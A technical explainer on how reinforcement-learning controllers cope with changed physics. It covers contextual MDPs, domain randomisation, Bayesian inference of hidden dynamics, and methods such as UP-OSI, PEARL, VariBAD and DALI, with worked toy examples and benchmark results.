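# Environment inference and invariance methods for reinforcement learning agents facing changed dynamics

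## Why does a trained agent fail when the dynamics change?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Engineers use it to build controllers for robots and vehicles. Trial and error on real hardware is slow and breaks things, so much of the learning happens in a simulator. A controller that does well there often does badly when the physics change. Two families of methods address this problem. Environment inference uses the agent's recent experience to estimate which physics it is facing, and adjusts the agent's behaviour to suit. Invariance methods look for features whose relation to the outcome stays the same across settings, and build the agent using only those features.

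*Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues, 2023) describes a legged robot that has learned to walk on a tiled floor. On asphalt, the friction is different and the robot may slip. Cargo on its back makes it heavier, may shift its centre of mass, and forces it to push harder to lift a leg. The task and reward are the same in each case, but the robot's actions have different effects.

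### States, contexts and returns

The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent sees a state s (joint angles and speeds, say), picks an action a and receives a reward. The world then moves to a new state s' with probability P(s'|s,a), where P is called the dynamics. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. As long as P never changes, a policy that looks only at the current state and always picks the same action in that state can do as well as any policy with a memory. This is no longer guaranteed when P can change, which is the source of much of what follows.

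Describing changed dynamics requires a family of MDPs. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) defines one, using websites as its motivating example. A visitor's age, location and device affect how the visitor responds to pages and advertisements. These stay fixed during the visit, and the site often cannot observe them. A contextual MDP consists of a set of contexts, a shared set of states and actions, and a function that maps each context c to an MDP with its own dynamics P^c and reward. The paper argues against including c in the state to form a single large MDP, because c never changes within an episode, so the large MDP would split into separate chains with no transitions between them, and the model would generalise less well.

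Two years earlier, Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013) had proposed a similar model for physical control in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*. Their examples are bats of different weights, cups holding different amounts of liquid, and cars that handle differently. A hidden parameter vector θ is drawn at random at the start of each task, stays fixed until the task ends, and determines the dynamics P(s'|s,a,θ), while the reward function stays the same across tasks. Formally, this is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent sees only part of the true state. POMDPs are hard to solve in general, but this one is easier because it is assumed to become an ordinary MDP once θ is known, and because θ is assumed to stay constant during each task, which gives the agent some hope of measuring it.

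An agent must generalise when the contexts at test time differ from those in training. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines the problem by a training set and a test set of contexts, each with a distribution over it. The aim is to maximise expected return on the test set. Zero-shot means that the network's weights stay fixed during the test, although a policy with memory may still change its behaviour within an episode. Researchers often also report the generalisation gap, which is the training return minus the test return. Kirk and colleagues point out that the gap is a poor guide on its own, because an agent that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero.

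### What can shift, and how far

A self-driving car, an example from the survey by Kirk and colleagues, can face several kinds of change. A different road surface changes how the car responds to the brake, which is a dynamics shift. Dusk changes what the camera records but not how the car handles, which is an observation shift. A new destination changes the reward. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) also separates a change in an object's mass from wear in a motor, which reduces the force that a given command produces. Both count as dynamics shifts here, since P(s'|s,a) covers the whole step from the command to the next state. The distinction between dynamics and observation matters more, because the right action may be different after a change in the brakes, whereas after a change of camera the right steering angle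 is the same and the agent only has to recognise the scene.

The other distinction is whether the test conditions fall inside or outside the training range. If a robot arm trains with loads between 1 and 5 kilograms, a test at 3.3 kilograms, a load it never met, is interpolation, and a test at 8 kilograms is extrapolation. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) tested both on six simulated control tasks in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Each task had a version with default physics, one that drew its parameters at random from a range around the defaults, and an extreme one that drew them from ranges on either side of it. Extrapolation proved harder than interpolation. Less expectedly, two ordinary learning algorithms of the time generalised better overall than two schemes designed for generalisation. Training on varied physics was enough for the ordinary algorithms to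 interpolate fairly well.

When several parameters vary, there is also an intermediate case, in which the agent has seen each value in training but not the combination. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, the agent trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or with gravity in that range while friction stays at 1, and is then tested with both at 0.5.

### A motor with an unknown sign

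A very small example shows why a change in dynamics can defeat an agent that sees its state perfectly. A point sits on a line at position s. The agent chooses a number a, and the point moves to

s' = s + c·a,

where c is the sign of the motor. It is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the agent does not see it. The cost is the square of s', so the aim is to land on zero. The point starts at s = 1.

An agent that knows c takes the action a = −c, which moves the point to 1 − c² = 0, so the cost is 0 under either sign of c.

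An agent that observes only s = 1 must choose the same action a in both cases. Its cost is (1 + a)² half the time and (1 − a)² the other half, which averages to 1 + a². The best such agent therefore does nothing (a = 0) and has a cost of 1. Randomising a is worse because it raises the expected cost to 1 plus the average of a².

Suppose the agent trains only with c = +1. It learns a = −1 and scores perfectly. When tested with c = −1, the same action takes it to 2, where the penalty is 4, four times the penalty for not moving. Uneven training data cause a milder version of this failure. If the sign is +1 in nine episodes out of ten, the best single action is −0.8, which gives a penalty of 0.04 when the sign is +1 and 3.24 when it is −1.

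Over many steps, a simple controller that plays a = −k·s, with k fixed, does no better. Each step multiplies the position by 1 − k when the sign is +1 and by 1 + k when it is −1. The error shrinks only if k is between 0 and 2 in the first case and between −2 and 0 in the second, so no single k works for both. The same obstacle appears in larger systems. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) gives collections of linear systems that no fixed linear feedback rule can stabilise together, although a single rule that also uses a short stretch of history can.

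An agent that uses its history can solve the toy problem in two moves. It first takes a small action a and observes the point move from s to s'. The ratio (s' − s)/a equals the sign, so the agent can then choose an action that moves the point to zero.

### Contexts that overlap and contexts that do not

Now suppose the agent knows the motor's sign but not its strength, which multiplies the command by 0.8 or 1.2, again with equal chance. The agent can play a = −1 and land on 0.2 or −0.2, with a penalty of 0.04 either way. If it keeps playing a = −s, its distance from zero shrinks fivefold at every step. The agent therefore loses almost nothing by not knowing the context, whereas with an unknown sign it loses everything it could have gained.

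Contexts overlap when a single policy without memory can do well in all of them, and otherwise they are non-overlapping. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) defines this precisely using regret, which is the return of the best policy for a context minus the return of the policy being evaluated, normalised for each task. Contexts are non-overlapping if there is some ε > 0 such that every policy that looks only at the state has regret of at least ε in at least one context. Taken literally, this definition is strict. Even the motor of unknown strength, in its one-step version, would count as non-overlapping because no single action can remove all the regret, so overlap is better treated as a matter of degree.

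In some families of environments, the same policy is best throughout. In cartpole, a standard exercise in which a cart must keep a pole upright, Doshi-Velez and Konidaris varied the pole's mass and length. They noted that this changes how the pole moves but not the best policy, which is to move the cart left if the pole falls to the left. Beukman and colleagues give a geometric example in which the goal changes instead of the dynamics. The agent must reach a circle on a plane, but each context has a different circle and the agent cannot see which one counts. If the circles share a common area, the agent can go straight there and lose little. If they lie apart, it has to visit them one after another, and Beukman and colleagues prove that the loss can then be arbitrarily large.

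### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation is the standard first defence against changed dynamics and the baseline for most work on the problem. It trains one policy over many sampled contexts without giving it the current context as an input. The best-known early statement of the method is *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained an object detector on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures and hoped that the real world would look to the model like "just another variation". *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, traces the idea to work in the 1990s that added random noise to sensors and actuators during learning. Newer methods vary the simulator's parameters, which for dynamics include masses, friction, motor strength and delays.

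*Physical AI* (2026) defines the method's objective as finding the policy π that maximises the average of J(π; ξ), where ξ stands for the simulator's parameters and J for the expected return under them. This averaging also affects the choice of individual actions. Many algorithms learn a Q-function, which estimates the return from taking action a in state s. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) states that, under randomisation, the learned Q-function approximates the average of the Q-functions of the separate contexts. For the motor of unknown sign, that average is −(1 + a²), which is highest when the agent does nothing (a = 0).

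Training on varied dynamics works well when the training and test contexts overlap. *GzDRL* (2026) tested this with a simulated quadrotor that balanced an inverted pendulum while its mass, inertia and motor response times varied by up to 10 per cent. Over 1,000 test episodes with varied physics, a policy trained on varied parameters earned an average reward of 643, compared with 440 for a policy trained on fixed ones. The policy trained on varied parameters had scored slightly lower during training, 398 against 428. Rewards varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations near 200.

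Wider training ranges are not always better, because a policy that has to be safe across the whole range becomes cautious throughout it. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that such a policy can be conservative even on the nominal robot, the one whose parameters match the designers' best estimate. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) measured how closely a humanoid followed a commanded forward speed. The error was 0.35 metres per second after training on narrow ranges, 0.20 on intermediate ones and 0.27 on wide ones, so on that robot too little variation did more harm than too much. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (November 2026) still treats this as an open problem for legged robots, whose policies can become overly conservative or fail when the mismatch is large.

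When contexts do not overlap, training for average return can only produce a cautious policy. Benad and colleagues prove a version of this for motors with flipped signs. Every memoryless policy has a mirror image that takes the opposite action in every state. Flipping the motor's sign makes a policy behave like its mirror image, so its average return over the two signs equals the average of the two policies' returns under the normal motor. If a policy and its mirror image cannot both make progress, that average is low for every memoryless policy. In the toy example, an action's score is the amount by which it lowers the cost, 1 − s'². The scores of a policy and its mirror image sum to −2a², so no memoryless agent gains anything on average, while an agent that knows the sign gains 1. Training for the worst case instead of the average does not help, because the larger of (1 + a)² and (1 − a)²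 is also smallest at a = 0.

Their experiments on the Actuator Inversion Benchmark, a set of simulated control tasks, show the same split. On tasks with overlapping contexts, domain randomisation without memory scored 0.71 on a normalised scale, level with a baseline that received the true context as an extra input. On tasks with non-overlapping contexts, it scored 0.41, while the baseline scored 0.74. The researchers sorted the tasks partly by how well strong agents without context did on them, which explains some of this contrast, but the size of the drop is still informative.

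The proof covers only policies that look at just the current state, so this isn't an argument against randomisation in general. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes how people often give the randomised policy a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step. Such a policy can in principle learn to make the small test push itself.

### Hidden information in a fully visible task

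So far the agent failed because it could not see the context. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows that the problem remains even when the agent can see the context, if it has trained on a limited number of contexts.

Their example is a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which succeeds 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that unambiguously marks the right enclosure. The robot can learn to read the maps of the training zoos perfectly, so ordinary training teaches it to use the map. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if it reads fewer than 95 per cent of new maps correctly, peeking would have worked better. The task is fully observed by the textbook definition, because the map contains everything the robot needs. But the robot doesn't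 know how maps correspond to enclosures in general, and it can't learn this with certainty from a finite set of zoos.

After training, many different MDPs remain consistent with the agent's experience, and each has some probability given that evidence. Ghosh and colleagues formalize this uncertainty as a POMDP. Each test episode begins with an MDP drawn from this distribution, and the agent must act in it until the episode ends without being told which one it is. They call this the epistemic POMDP because the MDP's identity is hidden by the agent's own lack of knowledge. If the prior probabilities are right, a policy's expected return in this POMDP equals its expected return at test time, so the same policy is best for both. The best policy for a POMDP generally needs memory, and the best policy without memory may need to choose actions with some randomness.

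In one guessing game, an agent sees a picture of a garment and guesses its label until it is right, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong guess. An agent trained with a standard algorithm on a fixed set of pictures repeated the same label at every step, because its first guess had always been correct in training. Suppose the evidence makes a new picture 70 per cent likely to show a shirt and 30 per cent likely to show a coat. An agent that keeps guessing "shirt" has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong at every step until the episode ends. An agent that remembers its first guess was wrong says "coat" next, and makes 0.3 wrong guesses on average. The best agent without memory guesses at random in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities, choosing "shirt" about 60 per cent of the time and "coat" about 40, and makes 0.92 wrong guesses on average.

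Ghosh and colleagues prove that generic methods that add randomness uniformly can do arbitrarily badly, because the right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent should be in each situation. They also show that the best policy may take actions that are suboptimal in every candidate MDP. The test push in the motor example is such an action, because if the sign were known, the best move would be to go straight to zero. Training an agent to be optimal in each of its training contexts does not reward such actions.

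One proposed remedy trains several policies on overlapping samples of the training contexts and penalises disagreement among them. It beat a standard algorithm on three of four video games with 200 training levels each and matched it on the fourth. When trained on only 50 levels of a maze game, the standard algorithm did worse on new levels than the random policy it had started from. These tests changed the game levels rather than the physics, so they support the general mechanism more than any particular claim about dynamics. The mechanism does apply to dynamics, though. A robot that has practised with only four payloads doesn't know how a fifth will affect its gait, even if it can read the exact payload off a gauge. The exception is when one policy is best in every MDP consistent with the evidence, because the agent can then follow that policy and doesn't need to know which MDP is real.

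That leaves two ways to do better than a compromise. The agent can infer from the last few transitions which dynamics are in force and act accordingly, as it does when it nudges the point and reads off the sign. Or it can rely on relations that stay the same when the dynamics change. Suppose the slippery floors in every training hall were the dark ones. A model fitted to all the data at once would learn to treat dark floors as slippery, while the relation between the forces on a foot and its slipping would hold in every hall, including new ones. A learner can find out which relation is stable, and discard the other, by comparing halls in which the link between colour and slipperiness varies.

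## How can an agent infer which dynamics it is in?

One small push reveals the motor's sign with certainty only if the motion has no noise. Real motion is noisy, so a push is only evidence for one context over another. The agent therefore needs a belief (a probability for each possible context) and a rule for updating it after each transition. Bayes' rule gives the exact update in small problems. In larger ones, neural networks do some or all of the calculation, and the methods differ mainly in the signal used to train those networks.

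### Updating a belief about a noisy motor

Suppose the point now moves to

s' = s + c·a + ε,

where ε is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The agent starts at s = 1 and gives each sign a probability of one half. It pushes with a = 0.5, and the point moves by 0.3, to 1.3.

If the sign is +1, the push alone would have moved the point by 0.5, so the noise must account for −0.2. If the sign is −1, the push alone would have moved it by −0.5, so the noise must account for 0.8. The noise density is proportional to exp(−ε²/0.5), which gives e^−0.08 for the positive sign and e^−1.28 for the negative one. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of these numbers, e^1.2, or about 3.3. The belief that c = +1 therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.77.

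In general, a push a followed by a movement d adds 2·a·d/σ² to the log odds, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The contributions of successive pushes add up, so their order doesn't matter. The expected contribution is proportional to the square of the push, so pushing twice as hard yields four times the evidence on average, and a push of zero yields none.

If only the next landing counts, the expected cost of an action is

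s² + 2·s·a·E[c] + a² + σ²,

because c² = 1 under either sign. This is lowest at a = −s·E[c]. With a belief of 0.77, E[c] is 0.77 − 0.23 = 0.54, so the best action from 1.3 is about −0.70, a little over half of the −1.3 that would be right if the sign were known to be positive. The expected cost is 1.45, compared with 1.94 for staying put and 0.25 for an agent that knows the sign.

E[c] starts at zero, so this rule gives a = 0. An action of zero yields no evidence, so E[c] stays at zero, and an agent that always optimises the next landing never learns the sign.

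Suppose the agent makes two moves and the total cost includes both landings. If it never pushes, noise alone brings the expected total to 1.25 + 1.50 = 2.75. If it opens with a probing push of 0.5, the expected cost of the first landing rises by 0.25 to 1.50, because half the time the push goes the wrong way. But the expected cost of the second landing falls by 0.73 to about 0.77, for a total of 2.27. With only one move left, the same push would just raise the expected cost.

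### Planning with beliefs

*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) describes the general form of this problem, which dates back to work on optimal experiments in the 1950s. A Bayes-adaptive MDP treats the pair (s, b) as the state, where b is the agent's current belief about the dynamics and rewards. The agent updates b by Bayes' rule after each transition. The best policy in this enlarged problem, called Bayes-optimal, seeks information only to the extent that doing so raises the expected return in the remaining time, as in the two-move example.

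For most interesting tasks, nobody can compute this policy. The designer usually doesn't know the right formula for the dynamics, the belief update is often intractable, and planning over all possible future beliefs is intractable even when the update is exact.

A common shortcut is posterior sampling. The agent draws one context from its belief, acts for a while as if it were true, updates the belief and draws again. This requires only a good policy for each context, but it can be wasteful. With a belief of 0.77 in the motor example, the agent would usually play −1.3, but 23 per cent of the time it would play +1.3. That move has an expected cost of 2.66, which is worse than not moving, although such a hard push would almost certainly reveal the sign.

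### Regression on the simulator's parameters

A simulator makes it easy to train a network to infer dynamics, because the true mass and friction are known in every episode. *Preparing for the Unknown* (Yu, Tan et al., 2017) introduces UP-OSI, a method that uses these known values to train two networks. The "universal policy" receives the state and the true parameters c, and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning over many sampled contexts. The "online system identification" network estimates c from the last three steps of states and actions, and is trained to minimize the squared error of its estimate. At test time all weights are frozen, and the policy receives the second network's estimate of c at every step instead of the true value.

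The researchers first trained the estimator on trajectories from a policy given the true parameters, so it had seen only competent behaviour. The combined system of estimator and policy performed much worse than the policy with the true parameters. An early estimation error made the policy act for the wrong dynamics, which produced movements unlike anything in the training data and led to further errors. The researchers then ran the combined system, recorded its trajectories along with the true parameters, and retrained the estimator on the enlarged dataset. After three to five rounds, the combined system performed nearly as well as the policy with the true parameters.

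Yu and colleagues tested this in simulation on four tasks: balancing a double pendulum with an unknown centre of mass, throwing a block of unknown mass, hopping on ground of unknown friction, and swinging up a pole of unknown length with an unknown weight at its tip. The hopper also ran along a track whose friction changed partway. The estimator followed the change, even though friction was constant within each training episode.

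The most surprising result was that, outside the training range, the policy clearly performed better with estimated parameters than with the true ones. Training used poles of 0.2 to 0.8 metres with weights of 0.1 to 1.0 kilograms, and the test went up to 1.4 metres and 1.9 kilograms. The researchers tentatively suggest that the estimator varies its output over time and in effect switches between behaviours the policy has already learned, whereas a true length outside the training range is an input on which the policy never trained.

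The method requires that someone can list the relevant parameters in advance and set them in a simulator. The largest case had four unknowns, two of them velocities. Yu and colleagues leave high-dimensional estimation as an open problem. Teacher–student methods for legged robots use a related two-stage design.

### Beliefs that a network learns to form

Other methods, from meta-reinforcement learning, don't need context labels. In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. The agent learns its own representation of the context, a short vector z, together with a network that infers z from experience.

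The standard example is PEARL, introduced in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues, 2019). The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a landmark and notes that researchers often use it as a benchmark. PEARL's encoder receives a set of transitions, each consisting of a state, action, reward and next state. It turns each transition into a normal distribution over z, with mean μₙ and variance vₙ, and multiplies these distributions together. The product is also normal. Its precision (one over the variance) is the sum of the separate precisions 1/vₙ, and its mean is the average of the μₙ weighted by those precisions. As with the motor's log-odds, the evidence adds up, and the order of the transitions has no effect.

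PEARL trains the encoder through the critic, the network that learns the Q-function, here Q(s,a,z). The loss is

(Q(s,a,z) − r − V(s',z))² + β·KL(q(z | transitions) ‖ N(0, I)).

The squared term compares the critic's estimate with the reward received plus the estimated value V of the next state. The KL term measures how far the inferred distribution q is from a standard normal one, and it discourages the encoder from storing more about the task than it needs. Rakelly and colleagues found that training z with this loss worked better than training it to reconstruct states and rewards. With this loss, z need not describe the physics, since two contexts with the same Q-function can share the same z.

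At test time, PEARL uses posterior sampling. It draws z from the prior, acts on that sample for a whole episode, adds the new transitions to the set, and draws again from the updated distribution. The weights stay fixed, but the agent needs complete episodes of practice, and the reported test scores are measured after two of them.

Rakelly and colleagues compared PEARL with earlier meta-learning methods on six simulated locomotion tasks. PEARL needed 20 to 100 times fewer training samples, and its final performance was 50 to 100 per cent higher on five of the six. Only one task varied the dynamics. It used a two-legged walker with random physical parameters, with 40 sets for training and 10 for testing. The other five varied the goal, the target speed or the direction. The test tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks, so these results don't measure extrapolation.

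VariBAD, the method of Zintgraf and colleagues, aims for good behaviour within the first episode. A recurrent network reads the states, actions and rewards so far and outputs a mean and a variance for a latent vector m, which plays the same role as z. A decoder then uses m to predict the whole trajectory, including the part that hasn't happened yet. At each time t, training maximises

E[log p(whole trajectory | m)] − KL(q(m | experience up to t) ‖ previous belief).

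Predicting the future requires m to encode information about states the agent has not yet visited. The KL term uses the previous step's belief as its prior, as in a Bayesian update.

The policy receives the state and the mean and variance of m, so the agent can act on its uncertainty, whereas PEARL's policy receives a single sample. An agent given E[c] = 0.54 can choose the cautious action −0.70, while one given only a sampled sign must choose between −1.3 and +1.3. At test time, Zintgraf and colleagues discard the decoder and run only the encoder and the policy.

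In a small grid with a hidden goal, a Bayes-optimal searcher took until the second episode to match an agent that knew the goal. VariBAD took until the third, and posterior sampling needed six episodes. On four locomotion tasks, only one of which varied the dynamics, VariBAD and a plain recurrent agent were the only methods that adapted within a single episode. PEARL started to do well in the third episode.

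Zintgraf and colleagues expect two separate failures when test dynamics fall outside the training distribution. The encoder's update will be wrong because it has learned to interpret evidence only from its training contexts. The policy may also choose poor actions when given an unfamiliar belief, even if that belief is correct.

### Learning how to probe

All of these methods infer the context from actions that also serve the task, but a policy that does the task well may reveal little about the context. Zhou, Pinto and Gupta (2019), in *Environment Probing Interaction Policies*, therefore trained a separate policy solely to probe the environment before the task begins.

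One method rewards a probing policy for actions that make other transitions easier to predict. It compares two models. The first predicts the next state from the state and action alone, and the second also receives a short vector computed from the probing trajectory. The reward is the amount by which the vector reduces prediction error on held-out transitions. The usual "curiosity" rewards instead send an agent to states that it predicts badly.

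To make the vector useful for prediction, the researchers placed several environments in the same state and applied the same action, so that only the hidden physics could explain the different outcomes. An additional loss pushed apart the vectors from different environments. This loss required knowing which trajectories shared an environment, but not the environment's parameter values. They trained the probing policy and the prediction model in alternation, then froze both and trained the task policy with the vector as an extra input. At test time the agent probes for a small fixed number of steps, computes the vector once and then starts the task.

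Zhou and colleagues tested the method on a one-legged hopper and a robot arm that strikes an object. The hopper had eight varying parameters, covering masses, joint damping and ground friction, while the object struck by the arm varied in mass and damping. On unseen parameter values, the method beat a randomised policy without memory, a recurrent policy and a version of UP-OSI, and it performed nearly as well as a policy given the true parameters. They also compared it with random probing, to check whether any movement would have revealed enough about the dynamics.

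Here the probe comes before the scored episode, so the agent never has to weigh information against reward. This suits a robot that can safely wiggle its joints before setting off better than a car on an icy road, which has to probe while driving. The vector also stays fixed for the whole episode, so the agent would miss a change in friction halfway through.

### Encoders trained to predict the next state

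The prediction error can also train the encoder directly on the agent's ordinary experience, without labels or a separate probing stage. *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2020) established this approach, called CaDM. A context encoder turns recent transitions into a vector z, and a separate model predicts the next state from the current state, the action and z. The loss also includes backward prediction, which predicts the earlier state from the later one. For the motor, the forward rule is s' = s + c·a and the backward rule is s = s' − c·a, and both require the sign of c.

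At test time, the encoder keeps updating z from recent transitions, and the agent can plan with the resulting model. Lee and colleagues also gave z to agents that don't plan with a model, and those agents generalised better too.

Benad and colleagues use the same principle for motors with flipped signs. Their encoder reads a sliding window of states, actions and changes of state, and is trained to minimise the squared error in predicting the next change. During training, they randomly blank out parts of the window so the encoder can't rely on any single cue. They also prevent the reward signal from altering the encoder, so that z reflects only the dynamics. A stable estimate matters more for a flipped motor than for a gradual change in mass, because a small error in z can lead the agent to choose the opposite behaviour.

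An encoder trained on a prediction loss learns about the context only if the context improves the prediction. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues, 2026) calls the possible improvement predictive headroom. It is how much knowing the true context would reduce the average prediction loss of an ideal model that already has the current state and action. Formally, it is the mutual information I(c; s' | s, a), measured on the states the agent visits and the actions it takes there.

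In one example, a hidden wind pushes an agent on a grid towards one wall. In the open, the agent drifts downwind, so it can already infer much about the wind from its position. Against the wall, the wind can't move it any further, so knowing the wind adds nothing. With the strongest wind and random actions, the average difference between contexts was 0.871 when all interior positions and winds were weighted equally, but the remaining headroom at the states the agent visited was only 0.077. Most of the designed variation was therefore of no use to a context encoder.

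The measure covers only one-step prediction under random actions, and a trained policy would visit other states. But it gives a reason to be careful with null results. If an encoder brings no improvement, it may be a bad encoder, or the current state may already contain what it was supposed to infer.

### DALI: inferring the context inside a world model

*Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Röder, Benad and colleagues, 2025) introduces DALI, a more recent and elaborate version of the idea. DALI builds on DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its world and then trains its policy on trajectories that the model generates.

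DreamerV3 summarises its situation with a memory h, which is the state of a recurrent network, and a random variable y, which describes the present moment. While the agent acts, it infers y from h and the current observation. When it imagines a future, it has no observation, so it predicts y from h alone. Other parts of the model reconstruct the observation and predict the reward and whether the episode continues.

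After training across many contexts, h could in principle contain an estimate of gravity. But h has a fixed size, and it must also keep track of positions, speeds and noise. DALI gives the job to a separate encoder, a small transformer that reads the last K observations and actions and outputs a vector z of eight numbers. The forward-prediction loss is

L_FD = E‖o′ − f(o, a, z)‖²,

where o is the current observation, o′ the next one, and f a small network that trains together with the encoder.

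An optional cross-modal loss ties z to Dreamer's own variable y:

L_cross = E‖y − A·z‖² + E‖z − B·y‖².

A and B are learned matrices. The first term discourages z from collapsing to a constant, since a constant could not reconstruct y. Röder and colleagues chose y over h because h contains details of the particular trajectory. But y changes at every step while gravity does not, so this loss may also lead z to encode short-lived details.

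There are two ways to feed z into Dreamer. Shallow integration adds z only to the input of the encoder that infers y, which passes the information to the memory at the next step. Deep integration passes z directly to the memory update, the observation, reward and continuation predictors, the policy and the critic. Dreamer's own losses don't change DALI's context encoder in either case. Later methods use a hypernetwork to generate network weights from z.

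At test time all weights stay frozen, and the encoder recomputes z at each step from the latest window. Early in an episode, zeros fill the missing part of the window, so the agent chooses its first actions with little or no evidence about the context.

### What the theorem assumes

Röder and colleagues prove that a short window can be enough to identify the context. They mainly assume β-mixing, which means that the dependence between observations K steps apart shrinks like e^(−λK). Under this and other conditions, z captures at least a fraction 1 − δ of the information about the context from windows whose length grows only as log(1/δ)/λ. With λ around 0.1, which they take as typical of their control tasks, they estimate that about 64 steps suffice, while an episode may last 1,000. Learning from windows of length K instead of episodes of length T reduces the required data by a factor of about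 T/K.

The mixing assumption makes sense only within a single context. When gravity differs between episodes, two distant windows from the same episode remain related because the same gravity shaped both, and the encoder has to find this lasting connection.

To make contexts distinguishable, the theorem needs an assumption about exploration in addition to mixing. Any two contexts must produce windows whose statistical difference grows in proportion to K. In the noisy motor example, an agent that always plays a = 0 violates this assumption and learns nothing about the sign, however long the window. Röder and colleagues acknowledge that the exploration assumption can fail when rewards are sparse, and that the mixing assumption can fail when the dynamics are slow.

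The theorem concerns the information in z, not the return. It guarantees only that DALI's memory holds no less information about the context than ordinary Dreamer's, up to an error that shrinks as the window grows. Experiments are needed to determine whether the policy does better.

### How much DALI gained

The main experiments used two simulated tasks. In Ball-in-Cup, the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup, with varying gravity and string length. In Walker, a two-legged figure walks forward, with varying gravity and motor strength. Gravity ranged from 4.9 to 14.7 in training, and the extrapolation tests extended this to 0.98 and 19.6, about a tenth and twice the normal value. String length ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 in training and from 0.03 to 0.6 in the tests. Motor strength ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training and from 0.1 to 2.0 in the tests. The researchers trained each method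 with 10 random seeds, on state readings and on camera images. In each run, they sampled 100 training contexts and varied either one parameter or both.

DALI's baselines include an ordinary DreamerV3 with domain randomisation and two context-aware agents that receive the true context as an input. The context-aware designs come from *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (Prasanna, Farid and colleagues, 2024) and match DALI's two forms of integration. One adds the true context only at the encoder, and the other passes it to the memory, the predictors, the policy and the critic.

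The scores are interquartile means (IQM), the average of the middle half of the results, which limits the influence of a few very good or very bad runs. In interpolation there was little to separate the methods. On Ball-in-Cup with state readings, DALI scored 0.949, and every method was between 0.92 and 0.95. The differences appeared in extrapolation:

| Task and input | Dreamer with randomisation | True context, encoder only | True context throughout | DALI |
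|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-in-Cup, states | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Ball-in-Cup, images | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Walker, states | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Quadruped, states | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.39 |

The Dreamer scores in the first three rows are calculated from the percentage gains that Röder and colleagues report. On Ball-in-Cup with state readings, DALI's score of 0.372 is 87.9 per cent higher than randomised Dreamer's. The gain is 4.0 per cent on Walker and 76.8 per cent in a supplementary test on the quadruped, a larger robot with 12 motors.

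The large percentage improvements are relative to a low baseline. On Ball-in-Cup, DALI recovered only about a quarter of the performance that randomised Dreamer lost between interpolation and extrapolation. Röder and colleagues estimated that a randomly chosen DALI run beats a randomly chosen run of randomised Dreamer with a probability only moderately above 0.6. An agent that scores 0.95 under familiar physics but 0.37 under unfamiliar physics hasn't solved the problem, even if it does better than the alternatives.

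The table also shows that DALI's best variant differs by task. The cross-modal loss helped on Ball-in-Cup and mostly hurt on Walker. Shallow integration did well on both, but on the quadruped the best agent used deep integration with the cross-modal loss, and the shallow version without that loss scored 0.326. A designer working with a new robot would not know in advance which variant to pick.

The researchers explain Walker's small gain by noting that its test range for motor strength is closer to the training range and that stronger motors simply scale the forces. Randomised Dreamer already scored 0.75 on Walker, and the true context didn't improve that score, so any inference method may have had little to add.

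### When the true context helped, and when it didn't

In extrapolation from state readings, the agent given the exact gravity surprisingly did worse on all three tasks than the one that had to infer it. Röder and colleagues suggest that networks given the true context overfit to the training values. A policy that has only received gravities up to 14.7 has not been trained to respond sensibly to an input of 19.6. This is consistent with the study by Yu and colleagues, where estimated parameters also outperformed the true ones on longer poles. One way to test the explanation would be to clip the true value to the training range before passing it to the policy.

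The results with images were more mixed. On Walker in extrapolation, the better context-aware agent scored 0.777 and DALI scored 0.758. Agents given the true context also scored higher in most of the tests with one parameter outside the training range and the other inside it. They led on Walker with both images and state readings, and on Ball-in-Cup with images, by 0.625 to 0.603. On Ball-in-Cup with state readings, DALI scored 0.683 and led by 1.9 per cent. Knowing the exact context seems to help most when the agent must also infer its state from images and when at least part of the context is familiar.

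The context-aware baseline shows how well one particular network performs when given the true context values. Outside the training range, a different network using estimated values can perform better, so the baseline is not the upper limit on performance that researchers often assume it to be.

### What the latent vector contains

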